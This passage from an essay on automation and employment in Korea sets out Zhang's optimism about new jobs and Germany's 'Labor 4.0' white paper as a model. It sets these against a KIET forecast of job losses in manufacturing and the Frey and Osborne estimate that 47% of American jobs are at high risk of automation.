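Zhang was optimistic mainly because of history. The car put coachmen out of work, but it created jobs that few people had predicted, for factory workers, salespeople, road builders and the officials who wrote traffic regulations. The example is a good reply to anyone who counts only the jobs a technology destroys, but it doesn't cover what happened to the coachmen, who may have been too old to retrain or have lived far from the new factories.

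Zhang wanted Korea to prepare for the change as Germany had with "Labor 4.0", a government white paper on automation, digitalisation, an ageing population and changing attitudes to work. The German labour ministry had consulted unions and employers before writing it, and Zhang saw it as a model for handling conflicts between the two sides before they became entrenched. Such talks mainly protect people who already have jobs, though, and graduates who cannot find a first job are not represented in them. Zhang also called for government-led education, which would reach graduates, but training helps them only if employers are still hiring beginners.

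Others had been more worried from the start. Three months after the match, *4차 산업혁명과 한국산업의 과제* (2016) ("The fourth industrial revolution and the tasks for Korean industry"), published by KIET, the state institute for industrial economics, predicted heavy damage to employment in manufacturing and some services. The institute expected entertainment and other creative industries to absorb only some of the workers. Zhang was more hopeful about manufacturing, a difference that matters a great deal for Korea. Writing about Korea's AI strategy, Hyea Won Lee and Young-Jin Choi of the World Bank cited Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's much-quoted estimate that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne had judged 70 occupations by hand and used a statistical model to extend the ratings to 702. Their figure measures what machines might be able to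 do, with no firm date, and leaves out any new jobs.
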